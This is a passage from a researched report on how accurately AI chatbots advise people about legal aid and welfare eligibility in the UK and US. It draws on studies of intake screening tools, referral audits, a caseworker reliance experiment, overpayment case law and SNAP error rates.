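| Capital, including savings | £8,000, or £3,000 for some immigration cases |

Disposable income is the hardest of the three to work out. Suppose an employee with no partner or dependants earns £1,650 a month and pays £170 in income tax and National Insurance and £750 in rent. The test deducts the tax and National Insurance, a £45 employee allowance for work expenses, and only £545 of the rent, which is the cap on housing costs for someone with no partner or dependants. That leaves £890, which is over the limit, so the tenant fails. A chatbot that missed the cap would deduct the full rent, get £685, and tell them they qualify.

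People on Universal Credit pass both income tests automatically but still have to pass the capital test. The person with £12,000 in savings in the earlier example could get Universal Credit but would still be £4,000 over the capital limit for legal aid. A chatbot that applies only the income rule could wrongly tell this person that they qualify.

People who pass the means test may still have to contribute to the cost of their help. For representation in court, someone with £700 of monthly disposable income may have to pay £180.65 a month, which is £121.85 plus 70% of their disposable income above £616. People who fail the test can still qualify in court proceedings about domestic violence and forced marriage, where a waiver removes the financial limits.

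Old training data does less harm here than with the LSC's limits because, according to the *Government response to legal aid means test review impact assessment civil*, the government had not raised the thresholds for more than a decade. The greater risk is that a chatbot presents a planned change as current law. The *Government response to Legal Aid Means Test Review* announced higher thresholds that would make over 2.5 million more people eligible for civil legal aid, but the April 2026 limits are still the old ones.

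### Why the type of case is harder to check

To qualify for civil legal aid in England and Wales, a person must pass a means test, and their case must be of a kind that legal aid covers (scope) and have a reasonable prospect of success (merits). *Work out who qualifies for civil legal aid*, the government's guidance for legal aid providers, lists all three requirements. The government's online checker covers only finances, and *Civil legal aid means testing* warns that the checker cannot determine whether a case is in scope or has merit. Someone the checker correctly finds financially eligible could therefore still not receive legal aid.

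In the United States, each legal aid office sets its own priorities. Steenhuis and Westermann (2024), in *Getting in the Door*, explain that these are difficult to automate because they differ between offices and can change from week to week as grants start and end and staff come and go. Some also depend on judgement, such as whether a home's need for repairs is "severe". A leaking roof and a broken heater might count, but it is less clear whether a flimsy front door does.

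The rules are also hard to find. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Can LLMs help streamline legal aid intake?* describes staff guides of up to seven pages, with more than 30 rules that can vary by ZIP code. Offices rarely publish these rules, partly out of a reasonable concern that people will misread them and wrongly rule themselves out. As a result, a general-purpose chatbot with web search usually can't find the rules that decide eligibility, and may instead generalise from another office's website.

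### One tenant, two offices

Suppose a single tenant in Missouri has an income of $18,000 a year and meets the LSC's citizenship rules, and her former landlord has kept her $500 deposit. Her income is under the LSC's limit wherever she lives in the state.

A tenant's dispute over more than $300 of her deposit qualifies for legal aid if she lives in the area that Mid-Missouri Legal Services covers. The local office in Kansas City will turn her away if she lives there. Of the three programmes that Steenhuis and Westermann studied, only Mid-Missouri took deposit disputes. A fourth, which they did not study, took all disputes between landlords and tenants.

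Mid-Missouri would also refuse the case if the landlord had kept $250. A chatbot therefore has to ask where the tenant lives and how much money is at stake, and it needs the right office's rules to know that the amount matters. Saying that legal aid in Missouri handles deposit disputes would send the Kansas City tenant to wait in a phone queue for help that office doesn't offer, while saying that it doesn't handle them would discourage the Mid-Missouri tenant from applying.

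### What the Missouri study found

Steenhuis and Westermann built an online screening tool with four Missouri legal aid programmes. Tenants enter their location and finances, and ordinary code checks these against the programmes' location and financial rules. Tenants then describe their problem in their own words, and the tool passes that description and the local office's rules to a language model. The model returns either an answer on whether the tenant qualifies or a follow-up question, with a maximum of ten questions.

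To test the method, the researchers used ChatGPT to draft tenant scenarios, reworded them, and settled on 16. They decided the correct first reply to each scenario under the rules of three programmes, which made 48 cases. The correct reply was to accept in 18 cases, refuse in 25 and ask a question in 5. They ran eight models on every case, for 384 results.

The main score was weighted F1. It combines precision and recall into one score for each of the three replies, then averages those scores, weighting each by the number of cases in which that reply was correct. The error counts in the table are calculated from each model's published precision and recall.

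| Model | Weighted F1 | Wrong acceptances | Wrong denials | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.82 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.69 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.62 | 4 | 0 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.60 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.59 | 8 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.56 | 7 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | | 49 | 3 | 83 |

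The errors add up to 135. The published figures imply that two more results are missing, both from Gemini, probably because it refused to process a scenario about domestic violence. That leaves 247 correct replies out of 384, or 64%.

The two models with the highest weighted F1 scores made all three wrong denials. The other six scored lower largely because they asked unnecessary questions. For a tenant who needs a lawyer, an extra question is a much smaller problem than a wrong denial, so weighted F1 is a poor guide to which model is safest.

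The low number of wrong denials also doesn't show that the models understood the rules well, because a tool that accepted everyone would make none. The researchers wrote the prompt mainly to avoid wrong denials, and the models seldom refused anyone. They correctly refused only 88 of the 200 cases that the offices would have turned away.

GPT-4-turbo came first, but the researchers had refined the prompt on that model and suspect this is why it beat newer ones. A prompt refined on Claude or Gemini might have changed the ranking. All eight models tested are now old.

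GPT-4-turbo's score also varied between offices, from 0.69 with Mid-Missouri's rules to 0.94 with Eastern Missouri's, which were the longest and most detailed. Clearer rules may help a model as much as they help new staff, though 16 cases per office is too few to be sure.

Some of the model's mistakes came from missing a detail in the rules, such as Mid-Missouri's $300 minimum. Others came from failing to connect the tenant's words to a legal category. For example, it did not identify a dispute about a support animal as possible disability discrimination.

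The researchers made mistakes too. In one scenario, a landlord had threatened to evict a tenant with a support animal but had not gone to court. The researchers had marked this as a refusal under the rules of the office that serves Kansas City and its suburbs. GPT-4-turbo instead asked which city the tenant lived in, which mattered because that office accepts tenants in Kansas City who are only at risk of eviction. The study did not test intake staff on the same cases, so it can't show whether the models make more mistakes than people do.

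### Full conversations

The 384 results cover only the first reply. To test whole conversations, the researchers played tenants who gave out a little information at a time. A managing attorney at Legal Services of Eastern Missouri reviewed the 11 transcripts, marked the result as correct in 8 (73%), and found that follow-up questions were missing in 63%.

Even so, the same attorney, who worked for one of the programmes that helped build the tool, rated it 5 out of 5 for overall satisfaction. Some of the missing questions may not have affected eligibility, because a lawyer deciding whether to take a case needs more information than a tool checking the minimum criteria.

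The Stanford Legal Design Lab's summary of the project says the models predicted acceptance or rejection "with 84% precision". That matches GPT-4-turbo's precision on acceptances, but across all eight models, 134 of 183 predicted acceptances (73%) were correct.

### Newer intake tools

The Missouri tool had been live for about six weeks when Steenhuis presented it in April 2025. It cost about five cents per use. Tenants can choose whether to use it, and those who get a negative prediction can still phone the office.

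Several later tools concentrate on identifying the legal problem. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) describes a classifier that sorts people's descriptions of their problems into 244 categories. It combines the votes of three cheap language models, a keyword search and an older machine-learning system, and asks follow-up questions if the result is unclear. Steenhuis tested it on 419 real enquiries to the Oregon State Bar's lawyer referral service. The right category was among its top two choices 97.37% of the time, compared with 96.66% for GPT-5 alone. That is a difference of about three enquiries, which Steenhuis thinks is probably not significant.

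The 97% figure makes the task look harder than it was. Staff had labelled about 300 of the enquiries only with one of 15 broad areas, such as family or criminal law, so for most of the test the classifier only had to choose the broad area. Some of the 11 errors appear to be the staff's. For example, they had filed a dispute about pandemic unemployment benefits under debt, while the classifier put it under unemployment.

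Finding the right category helps, because a person who asks for the wrong kind of lawyer may lose weeks, but it doesn't show whether anyone will take the case for free. The classifier could correctly label the $500 deposit dispute as a landlord-tenant problem in both Mid-Missouri and Kansas City and still miss that only one office accepts it. Steenhuis did not measure whether faster referrals led to better outcomes.

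The Oregon State Bar's Lawyer Referral Service now offers the public an AI matching tool that takes three or four minutes to use. The tool is for people who want to hire a lawyer, so a good match may not help someone who can't pay.

Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*, a conference report from a company that makes software for volunteer legal work, describes two pilots closer to legal aid. In Virginia, callers describe their problem to a voice system, which classifies it and recommends where to send it. In Mid-Missouri, people type their problem, and the system identifies the area of law and checks eligibility. Users there can correct the system if it misreads their description. Paladin gives no accuracy figures for either pilot.

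Other projects are at an earlier stage. Students at the Stanford Legal Design Lab worked on housing intake with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in 2024 and 2025. The lab reports that its 2026 legal aid projects need "a great deal more work" before they are ready for a pilot.

### Where general-purpose chatbots send people

People who use ChatGPT or Claude don't have a legal aid office's intake rules in the prompt, so a useful answer might be to name the right office and explain how to apply. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) measured how often models refer people to legal help. They built scenarios from 65 US court cases on subjects including foreclosure, bankruptcy and immigration, and collected 26,910 replies from 23 models.

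The models suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organisation in 81.0% of replies. Strong recommendations, such as "you should contact an attorney", appeared in 61.5%. That share ranged from 38.8% for OpenAI's chat-latest to 96.0% for Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model.

These figures probably overstate how much the replies would help someone without money, because advice to consult a lawyer counts as a referral even if the person can't afford one. The audit also did not check whether a suggested office covered the person's area, took their type of case or accepted people with their income.

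The evidence is weak for Escher and colleagues' conclusion that newer models refer people less often. The trend is in that direction, but chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 8% of the time (p = 0.077). The fall within a conversation is much clearer, with referral rates dropping between the first and second replies for 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 percentage points.

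This could matter because many people don't ask for legal help in their first message. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) analysed real chatbot conversations and found 972 in which someone wanted legal guidance. In 31.4% of these, the request came after the opening message, although a model assigned these labels and nobody checked the timing separately. Someone might ask for help with a letter to their landlord and only later mention a court date. If referrals become less likely as a conversation continues, that person may never hear about legal aid.

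Mohseni and Spanakis also trained small models to detect when a user wants legal guidance. Among the models given full conversations, the best was right on 84.5% of 200 conversations. A chatbot could use such a model to prompt a referral at any point, but it would still need an accurate list of offices and what they cover.

The lawyers who reviewed a sample of the transcripts for Escher and colleagues found that the chatbots often failed to ask for essential facts. In foreclosure cases, some recommended filing for bankruptcy to stop a sale without asking about the homeowner's finances. A chatbot that doesn't ask about income also can't apply a means test for legal aid.

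Testers could measure how well a model judges eligibility by asking about two single people in the same town with the same legal problem, one with an income of $19,000 and the other with $21,000. A good reply would give the current income limit, name the legal aid office that covers the town, and mention that the office may make an exception for the person with the higher income. Repeating the test with a foreclosure would show whether the model's answers reflect the higher limit that some offices use in those cases.

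### Whether to favour acceptance

No screening tool will be right every time, so its designers have to decide which mistakes to risk. Steenhuis and Westermann chose to accept doubtful cases to avoid turning away eligible people. As a result, some ineligible callers join the phone queue and take up time that staff could have spent on someone they can help.

The choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *p* be the chance that the office would take the case, *L* the loss from wrongly turning an eligible person away, and *C* the cost of a wasted call to staff and callers. Sending the person to the office is better when:

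*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If missing out on a lawyer is 20 times as bad as making a wasted call, the tool should discourage someone only when their chance of qualifying is below 1 in 21, or about 5%. The figure of 20 is invented, but it could easily be higher for a tenant about to be evicted.

*C* isn't fixed, though, because in a long queue each wasted call delays everyone behind it. An eligible person who hangs up after an hour loses their chance of help, just like one the tool turned away. Virginia Legal Aid Society receives about 18,000 calls a year, and Paladin reports waits of up to two hours in the state. Offices also lack the money to help every eligible applicant, and a tool that sends them more people doesn't increase the number of lawyers.

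Whether a lenient tool lengthens the queue depends on who uses it. Suppose half of those 18,000 callers have cases the office doesn't take. If all 9,000 of them tried the tool first and it wrongly encouraged one in five, the other 7,200 would no longer need to call. The queue would be shorter than with no tool, though longer than with a stricter one. But if the tool also encouraged 8,000 people who would never have phoned, the queue would be longer than with no tool. Some of the new callers would be eligible people who had assumed they weren't, and reaching them is a benefit even though it adds to the office's workload.

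For a tool that people use before calling, it is probably better to favour acceptance. A wrong denial can stop someone who would otherwise have got help, while most ineligible callers would have joined the queue without the tool anyway. Asking another question is often better still, because it takes the tenant a minute and takes no staff time. After a negative prediction, the office can also keep its phone number on the screen, as the Missouri tool does, and suggest another organisation that takes such cases.

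Offices would still need to check for eligible people the tool had wrongly screened out, since those who accept a prediction that they're ineligible don't appear in the call records. Staff could phone a random sample of people who got that prediction, with their consent, and do a full intake. If one in 20 turned out to qualify, the office could weigh the eligible people it had missed against the hours the tool had saved, and adjust how readily the tool predicts that someone is ineligible.

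## What happens when people act on the answer

Someone who acts on a wrong answer can miss out on a benefit, apply too late, waste time on a claim that fails or be overpaid. Wrong advice about what to report could also lead to a fraud allegation. Jo and colleagues note that SNAP recipients who don't meet the programme's continuing requirements, such as reporting changes, can lose their benefits or face criminal charges.

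No published case seems to link any of these outcomes to a chatbot's answer about benefits. The lack of cases is weak evidence that such harm is rare, because wrongly telling people they are ineligible seldom leaves a record, and someone who reaches a tribunal may not mention where they got the wrong information.

### Documented cases

The closest case involving a chatbot's advice concerns employment. Someone in Australia consulted ChatGPT, then asked the Fair Work Commission, which rules on workplace disputes, to accept a claim filed more than two years late. The commission found "no basis" for the chatbot's advice. An article on the legal news site Mondaq suggests that the advice may have encouraged the person to file, but adds that the application would have failed anyway.

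In a UK case about Covid grants for self-employed people, AI played a part only at the appeal. A company director claimed the grants after reading official guidance that did not explicitly exclude people who worked through limited companies. The tax authority, HMRC, added the exclusion the next day and later sought the money back, according to the tax information site Ross Martin. The director then filed a draft argument citing three tribunal decisions that did not exist, according to *Guidance from the Upper Tribunal on using AI* by the UK accountancy body ICAS. Unclear guidance may have led to the mistaken claim, but the invented decisions could only have weakened his defence.

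Cases about bad advice from other people show what could happen when a chatbot wrongly tells someone they are ineligible. A man in Canada did not claim Employment Insurance, the country's unemployment benefit, because his mother told him he wouldn't qualify. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada did not accept this as a reason to backdate his late claim.

Not knowing about a deadline is no excuse either. In the Social Security Tribunal of Canada's *AZ v Canada Employment Insurance Commission* (2025), a woman asked the tribunal to treat her May 2025 claim as if she had made it in January 2024. The tribunal refused because claimants must take "reasonably prompt steps" to learn their rights, and said she could have phoned or visited a government office. Neither claimant had used a chatbot, and it is unclear whether asking one would count as a reasonable step.

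### What people report in surveys

Surveys suggest that harm from chatbot advice in general is common. The comparison service Uswitch found that 23% of AI users in the UK said wrong advice had caused them a real problem, according to Advanced Television's *Research: 5m+ Brits harmed by AI chatbot advice* (2026). About a quarter of them, or roughly 6% of AI users, apparently lost money. Almost one in five UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion.

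*When managing your money, take a chatbot's 'confidence' with a grain of salt* (PBS News, 2026) reports that 19% of 2,000 US adults told Pearl.com they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Pearl.com is a platform for professional services, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Neither survey was about benefits, and nobody seems to have checked the reported losses. Surveys like these can also miss people who were wrongly told they don't qualify, because those who believe it won't report the missing payments as a loss.

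### The experiment with Los Angeles caseworkers

The best evidence on how wrong answers about benefits affect the people who read them comes from a randomised experiment by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*. They recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, with four years' experience on average. The caseworkers help people apply for many programmes but do not decide claims.

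To make the questions realistic but difficult, the researchers started from mistakes found in official audits of SNAP cases, such as unreported income. They used GPT-4 to draft 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP, and at least two professional SNAP auditors verified each answer. One question is whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. An older or disabled client can, but other adults cannot.

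Each caseworker answered 45 of these questions, and the researchers asked them not to use Google or a chatbot of their own. A control group of 31 saw only the questions and some facts about the client. The other 94 also saw a suggested answer, which appeared gradually as if a chatbot were typing it.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the suggestions in advance, and experts helped choose the most helpful correct ones and the most plausible wrong ones. This let the researchers set the accuracy of each caseworker's chatbot, from 53% to 100%. The table groups the ten accuracy levels they used.

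| Accuracy of suggestions | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' average score | Gain over control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% | not applicable |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% | 8.1 points |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% | 24.2 points |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% | 27.3 points |

Even the least accurate suggestions helped on average, mainly because the questions were hard. Guessing would have scored 20–25%, and the control group got only about half right. The suggestions did not save time. The median answer took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

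### Why better suggestions stopped helping

Caseworkers' scores rose with the accuracy of the suggestions but began to level off once accuracy reached about 80%. The top two groups differed by only about three points, which could easily be due to chance. On hard questions, caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, compared with 22% for the control group, but they would have scored 100% if they had followed every suggestion.

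Gosciak and colleagues believe that caseworkers didn't trust the chatbot enough. The caseworkers' estimates of its accuracy also barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots.

That habit would explain much of the plateau. If a chatbot is always right, a caseworker can answer correctly only by agreeing with it, so someone who agrees 70% of the time will score 70%. Inattention may also have contributed, because 37% of participants failed an attention check. But the results were in the same direction among those who passed, so inattention probably isn't the whole explanation.

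For comparison, the researchers tested a real chatbot that Nava, a public services technology company, had developed for Los Angeles caseworkers. It answered 85% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, a level at which further improvements in accuracy helped little. On open-ended versions of the questions, which are closer to what people type, it scored 76%. That falls between the table's two lowest bands of chatbot accuracy, so the gain in practice might be between 8 and 24 points. One of the researchers works for Nava Labs, and a third of the participants had taken part in Nava's chatbot pilot.

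### How much damage a wrong suggestion did

Gosciak and colleagues measured the effect of single suggestions on the 35 questions for which they had a plausible wrong answer. The control group got 38% of these right. A correct suggestion raised that to 73%, while a wrong one lowered it by 18 points to about 20%, which is no better than guessing.

Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which about three-quarters of the control group answered correctly. They cut accuracy on these questions by about two-thirds, which means many caseworkers got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. There were only four easy questions, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

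These figures can show how accurate a chatbot must be before it does more good than harm. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cost about 50 points, and a correct one could add at most 25, because caseworkers already scored 75%. If *a* is the chatbot's accuracy, it helps on average only when:

25 × *a* > 50 × (1 − *a*), or *a* > 2/3

This is a minimum because correct suggestions may have added less than 25 points. On hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one could subtract at most 22, so a chatbot would help if it was right more than about a third of the time. The same chatbot could therefore help with unusual cases but do harm in routine ones.

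These calculations weight all mistakes equally. The experiment did not separate false negatives from other errors, and it measured caseworkers' answers rather than what happened to clients.

### What this means for claimants

Claimants usually know less about SNAP than caseworkers do, so they would have more to gain from a chatbot on a multiple-choice test and less to lose. Someone who would get 25% right by guessing can lose at most 25 percentage points from wrong suggestions.

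A test forces everyone to choose an answer, whereas a claimant who is unsure can apply and let the agency decide. A wrong "no" from a chatbot may stop them from applying. For someone who qualifies, being unsure can therefore be better than being wrongly certain that they don't, but a test that marks both as failures doesn't measure this difference.

Claimants also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. A caseworker can ask a colleague or notice that an answer conflicts with an earlier case, while a claimant may be dealing with the rule for the first time. The experiment gave caseworkers the relevant facts about each client, so it did not test what happens when the deciding fact is missing.

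Only one study of benefit claimants, by Jo and colleagues, seems to bear on this. Five of the ten SNAP applicants in it accepted the chatbot's answers without checking them, and on average the participants rated its competence at 4.1 out of 5. All ten had previously had a SNAP application refused, nine had a university or professional degree, and the researchers recruited them through a Reddit forum about SNAP. People with less experience of SNAP might find errors even harder to spot, but the participants might have checked more carefully if their own food money had depended on the answer.

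### Reliance on chatbots in other fields

Studies on other subjects also find that people often follow wrong answers. In a test of general information searches, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. People more familiar with chatbots also did worse when the answer was wrong. Familiarity may therefore not protect claimants from wrong answers as chatbots become more common.

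*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested community health workers in India, who followed 84.7% of a chatbot's correct answers and 58.7% of its wrong ones. They followed 90% of wrong answers from a version presented as a friend, but 9.1% from one associated with the health department.

This result is some evidence against the idea that an official name makes people less critical, but it may rest on a small number of answers. Health workers may also know enough to question their own department, whereas a claimant may not be able to question a benefits agency in the same way.

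People may also be persuaded by wrong answers because they miss the signs of an error or think the system knows better than they do. The second International AI Safety Report gives both explanations, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The caseworker experiment fits the first explanation better, because participants were poor at judging the chatbot's quality and ignored many of its correct answers.

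### Who repays an overpayment in the UK

If DWP pays someone too much Universal Credit, it can recover the money even when the mistake was its own. The Upper Tribunal decision in *The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v IL* (2025) makes this clear, although it concerns another benefit that follows the same rule. IL, a university lecturer with multiple sclerosis, had to stop work and claimed new-style Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. He declared his pension on the form, but DWP did not take it into account and overpaid him £8,835.87 over about 19 months.

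DWP began recovering £200 a month, so the debt would take more than three and a half years to clear. IL appealed, and a first tribunal ruled that DWP could not recover the money because it had not considered the effect on his family. The Upper Tribunal overturned that ruling, holding that DWP may recover such overpayments however they arise and that claimants can appeal only the amount.

Someone who relied on a chatbot would be in at least as weak a position as IL. IL had given DWP the correct information, while the claimant in the earlier example left out cryptoassets on a chatbot's advice.

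The claimant can still ask DWP to waive the debt and, if it refuses, ask the High Court to review whether it made that decision lawfully. This is much harder than an ordinary appeal.

A woman known as K won a High Court case in 2023 against DWP, which had wrongly told her she was entitled to a payment. The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a UK charity, says the case establishes that claimants can defend themselves by showing a "legitimate expectation", meaning they reasonably relied on what DWP told them. However, the government's lawyer in IL's case pointed out that the judge did not cancel K's debt herself, so DWP had to make the decision again.

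According to ITV's *The DWP is chasing the poorest for millions of pounds of its own mistakes* (2023), this defence is likely to work if the claimant gave DWP all the relevant information, DWP wrongly told them they could keep the money, and repayment would be unfair, for example because they had already spent it on essentials. Hardship alone does not guarantee a waiver.

An answer from ChatGPT or Claude would not meet these conditions because it does not come from DWP. GOV.UK Chat is a harder case. The Government Digital Service runs it, so a claimant would have to argue that its answer counted as advice from DWP. They would also have to show that DWP had the full facts, which a short question to a chatbot is unlikely to provide.

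### When official advice is wrong in the US

Wrong official advice seldom binds the US government either. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security official wrongly told a woman in person that she did not qualify for a benefit, and she left without applying. The Supreme Court ruled that his mistake did not entitle her to the payments she had missed. A chatbot could give the same kind of false negative.

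In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy employee with a disability pension asked a personnel office how much he could earn and received an outdated rule. He earned too much and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that he could not recover them, because the government cannot pay benefits that the law does not authorise. The ruling concerns federal benefits, so courts could treat advice from a state's chatbot about a state programme differently.

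Benefit overpayments can be much larger than the sums people lose by following a chatbot's everyday money advice. The Social Security Administration told a woman in her mid-seventies that she owed $35,000 after four years of overpayments, according to CBS News' *Social Security overpaid a woman by $35,000*. If she couldn't repay within 30 days, the agency planned to halve her payments for two years, leaving her with about $1,350 a month. The agency sends overpayment notices to roughly two million people a year, and CBS News reports that recipients must repay even when the agency is at fault.

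The Social Security Administration can waive an overpayment. Money Talks News' *Social Security Can Now Take Half Your Check Due to Overpayment* explains that to get a waiver, people must show that the overpayment was not their fault, and either that they can't afford to repay it or that repayment would be unfair. If they request a waiver or appeal within 30 days, the agency does not collect the money until it has decided.

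Meeting the conditions for a waiver can be difficult even for people who report everything. Boston 25 News' *Peabody mom says Social Security wants $60K repayment from autistic son* (2026) describes a mother who says she reported her son's wages every month. The agency still demanded $60,150 and refused a waiver, and she has appealed. Someone who didn't report wages because a chatbot told them they didn't need to would probably find it harder to show they were not at fault.

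### What the terms of official chatbots add

Warnings on official chatbots make it harder for users to argue that they reasonably relied on a wrong answer. Which? reports that people who use GOV.UK Chat for tax questions remain responsible for any tax they owe and could face a penalty. HMRC may have to stand by its own wrong advice, but only if the person reasonably relied on it and enforcing the law would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

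HMRC also considers whether the advice was clear and unconditional, whether it affected what the person did, and whether they would be worse off. GOV.UK Chat includes links to the guidance and repeated instructions to check its answers, so Which? thinks a chatbot error is unlikely to be enough to overturn a penalty. HMRC could argue that the opening "No" in the heating answer described earlier was conditional, because the answer later suggested checking total income.

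Which? was writing about tax, and benefits law might treat the warnings differently. If it doesn't, a warning could protect the government but not users who don't check.

DWP could reduce this unfairness by using its existing power to waive overpayments when a claimant can show that GOV.UK Chat misled them. A waiver would not help people who did not claim because the chatbot wrongly told them they were ineligible. For them, the government would need a rule that lets a claim start from the date of the wrong answer.

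Either remedy would depend on proof of what the chatbot told the user. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat keeps a user's conversation history for 90 days and its logs for 12 months. But DWP first asked IL about his pension more than 17 months after he claimed, and both Social Security demands covered about four years. The conversation could therefore have been deleted before anyone found the overpayment, unless the user had saved a dated copy.

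## Compared with helplines, calculators and no advice

A chatbot that gives wrong answers a quarter of the time would be a poor substitute for an experienced benefits adviser, but it might still be better than nothing for someone who can't get through to a helpline. Most accuracy tests can't show whether people would be better off using a chatbot, because they compare its answers with the correct ones rather than with the help people would otherwise get.

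### How accurate is accurate enough

Vals AI and its partners concluded from their SNAP test that "nothing suggests AI is to be trusted with benefits guidance". They argue that users can't tell which answers are wrong, and that a wrong answer can cost a family its food money. They want states to steer residents towards trusted sources instead. A state helpline, however, only helps people who can get through. Their objection is to general-purpose models, not to all chatbots. Vals AI suggests that agencies build their own chatbots, each limited to one state or one stage of a claim, using internal manuals that the public can't see, and check them against real claimants' questions before release.

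Propel is more optimistic about future models. In its 2025 comparison, newer models handled a savings question far better than those released about 18 months earlier. If progress continued at that pace, advice to avoid chatbots would soon be out of date. Some evidence also suggests that imperfect answers already help. Caseworkers in the Los Angeles experiment scored 49% unaided and did better on average even with the least accurate suggestions, though the experiment did not measure whether a wrong "no" stops claimants from applying.

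The UK minister Ian Murray claimed that GOV.UK Chat is more accurate than "the human context". He also said it had been "tested to essentially destruction" and would free up call centre time. The argument for greater accuracy is that the chatbot answers from current guidance, while a call handler may misremember a rule. LBC reports the chatbot's 90% test score but no equivalent score for staff, and the comparison requires both. It is also unclear whether Murray was comparing the chatbot with call handlers or with people searching the website themselves.

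Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI without an evaluation probably violates the constitutional right to due process. They start from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case on fair procedure, under which courts consider how likely a process is to deprive someone of a benefit by mistake. An agency can't know this risk for a chatbot, or for the staff it would replace, without measuring both. Ho and colleagues don't favour either one. One of their examples is Michigan's automated fraud detection system, which accused nearly 40,000 unemployment claimants of fraud and was wrong about 93% of the time.

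The views conflict less than they seem to because they make different comparisons. Vals AI compares chatbots with the right answer, Propel compares new models with old ones, and Murray compares a chatbot with people. Only Ho and colleagues' position requires an agency to find out how good the alternative to a chatbot is.

### What SNAP's official error rates measure

US states review a sample of the cases in which they refused, suspended or ended a household's SNAP benefits, and federal officials recheck some of them. These reviews produce the case and procedural error rate. USDA counts a case as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice was late or unclear, or the state did not follow the correct procedure. The national rate rose from 34.01% in fiscal 2019 to 44.52% in fiscal 2023, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality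 Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025).

The table's 2023 figures are from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2024), and its 2024 figures are from the next edition (2025).

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 9.34% | 7.07% |
| Missouri | 17.20% | 22.22% |
| Utah | 28.33% | 67.15% |
| United States | 44.52% | 43.81% |
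| South Carolina | 80.88% | 41.10% |
| Georgia | 82.40% | 82.30% |

*State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), from North Carolina's health department, gives a later national figure of 38.34%, which appears to be for fiscal 2025.

Utah's rate more than doubled in a year and South Carolina's halved. Changes that large probably have more to do with notices and procedures than with how well caseworkers understand the rules, since one badly worded standard letter can make every refusal that uses it count as an error.

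The 44% figure therefore does not mean that 44% of the households that states turned away were eligible. A Food Research & Action Center post on SNAP error rates (FRAC, 2026) makes a similar mistake when it says that states with rates above 50% have wrongly refused or cut off more than half of eligible applicants and participants. The rate includes faulty notices, and it is a share of refusals and terminations rather than of eligible people.

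The states' 44% error rate also can't be compared with a chatbot's 23% failure rate on checklist items in Vals AI's test, so the lower figure doesn't show that the chatbot is better. A caseworker decides a whole case from documents and must send a valid notice, while the chatbot has to satisfy a checklist about one question.

The payment error rate, which covers only households that receive SNAP, counts both overpayments and underpayments, and was 10.62% of benefits in fiscal 2025 (USDA, 2026). From 2027, states with high rates will have to pay between 5% and 15% of benefit costs. FRAC points out that a state that refused every applicant would have an error rate of zero, and that in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for states with few wrongful refusals. States therefore have a stronger financial reason to prevent false positives than false negatives.

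### When nobody answers the phone

A federal court ruled that Missouri's SNAP call centre was so congested that it violated applicants' right to due process, even though the state's error rate looks good in the table. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) examines the court records. Applicants must complete an interview, and nearly half of all refusals were for missing this step rather than for being ineligible. Callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Some plaintiffs had called ten to twenty times without getting through.

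FRAC explains how a state can have a low official error rate even when many eligible people never get through on its phone line. If an applicant can't reach a caseworker for the interview, the state records the refusal as correct, for "failure to complete interview", and the error rate leaves it out.

The problem extends beyond SNAP. Daw and colleagues cite a check by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, which called the Social Security Administration every hour. Waits were as long as 100 minutes, and only half of the calls reached a person.

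A chatbot can't conduct the SNAP interview, because federal rules reserve eligibility work for civil servants hired on merit. It could still answer general questions that would otherwise go to the same workers. Missouri had 200 to 300 staff taking both kinds of call, but estimated it needed more than 400 on interviews alone to answer 80% of calls within two minutes.

A chatbot that resolves some callers' questions could shorten a helpline's queue by more than the number of calls it replaces. Daw and colleagues built a mathematical model in which people who hang up call again, so a long queue creates more calls and grows longer. Each question the chatbot resolves would then also prevent some repeat calls. But a confusing answer would lengthen the queue if it led people to call the helpline to check.

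Agencies should also compare a chatbot with other ways of spending the money. In a Los Angeles field experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, letting applicants phone for an interview when it suited them increased approvals by 6%. Their model suggests that Missouri could reach its target with fewer extra staff if it shortened calls or required households to renew less often.

### How the US tax agency checks its helpline

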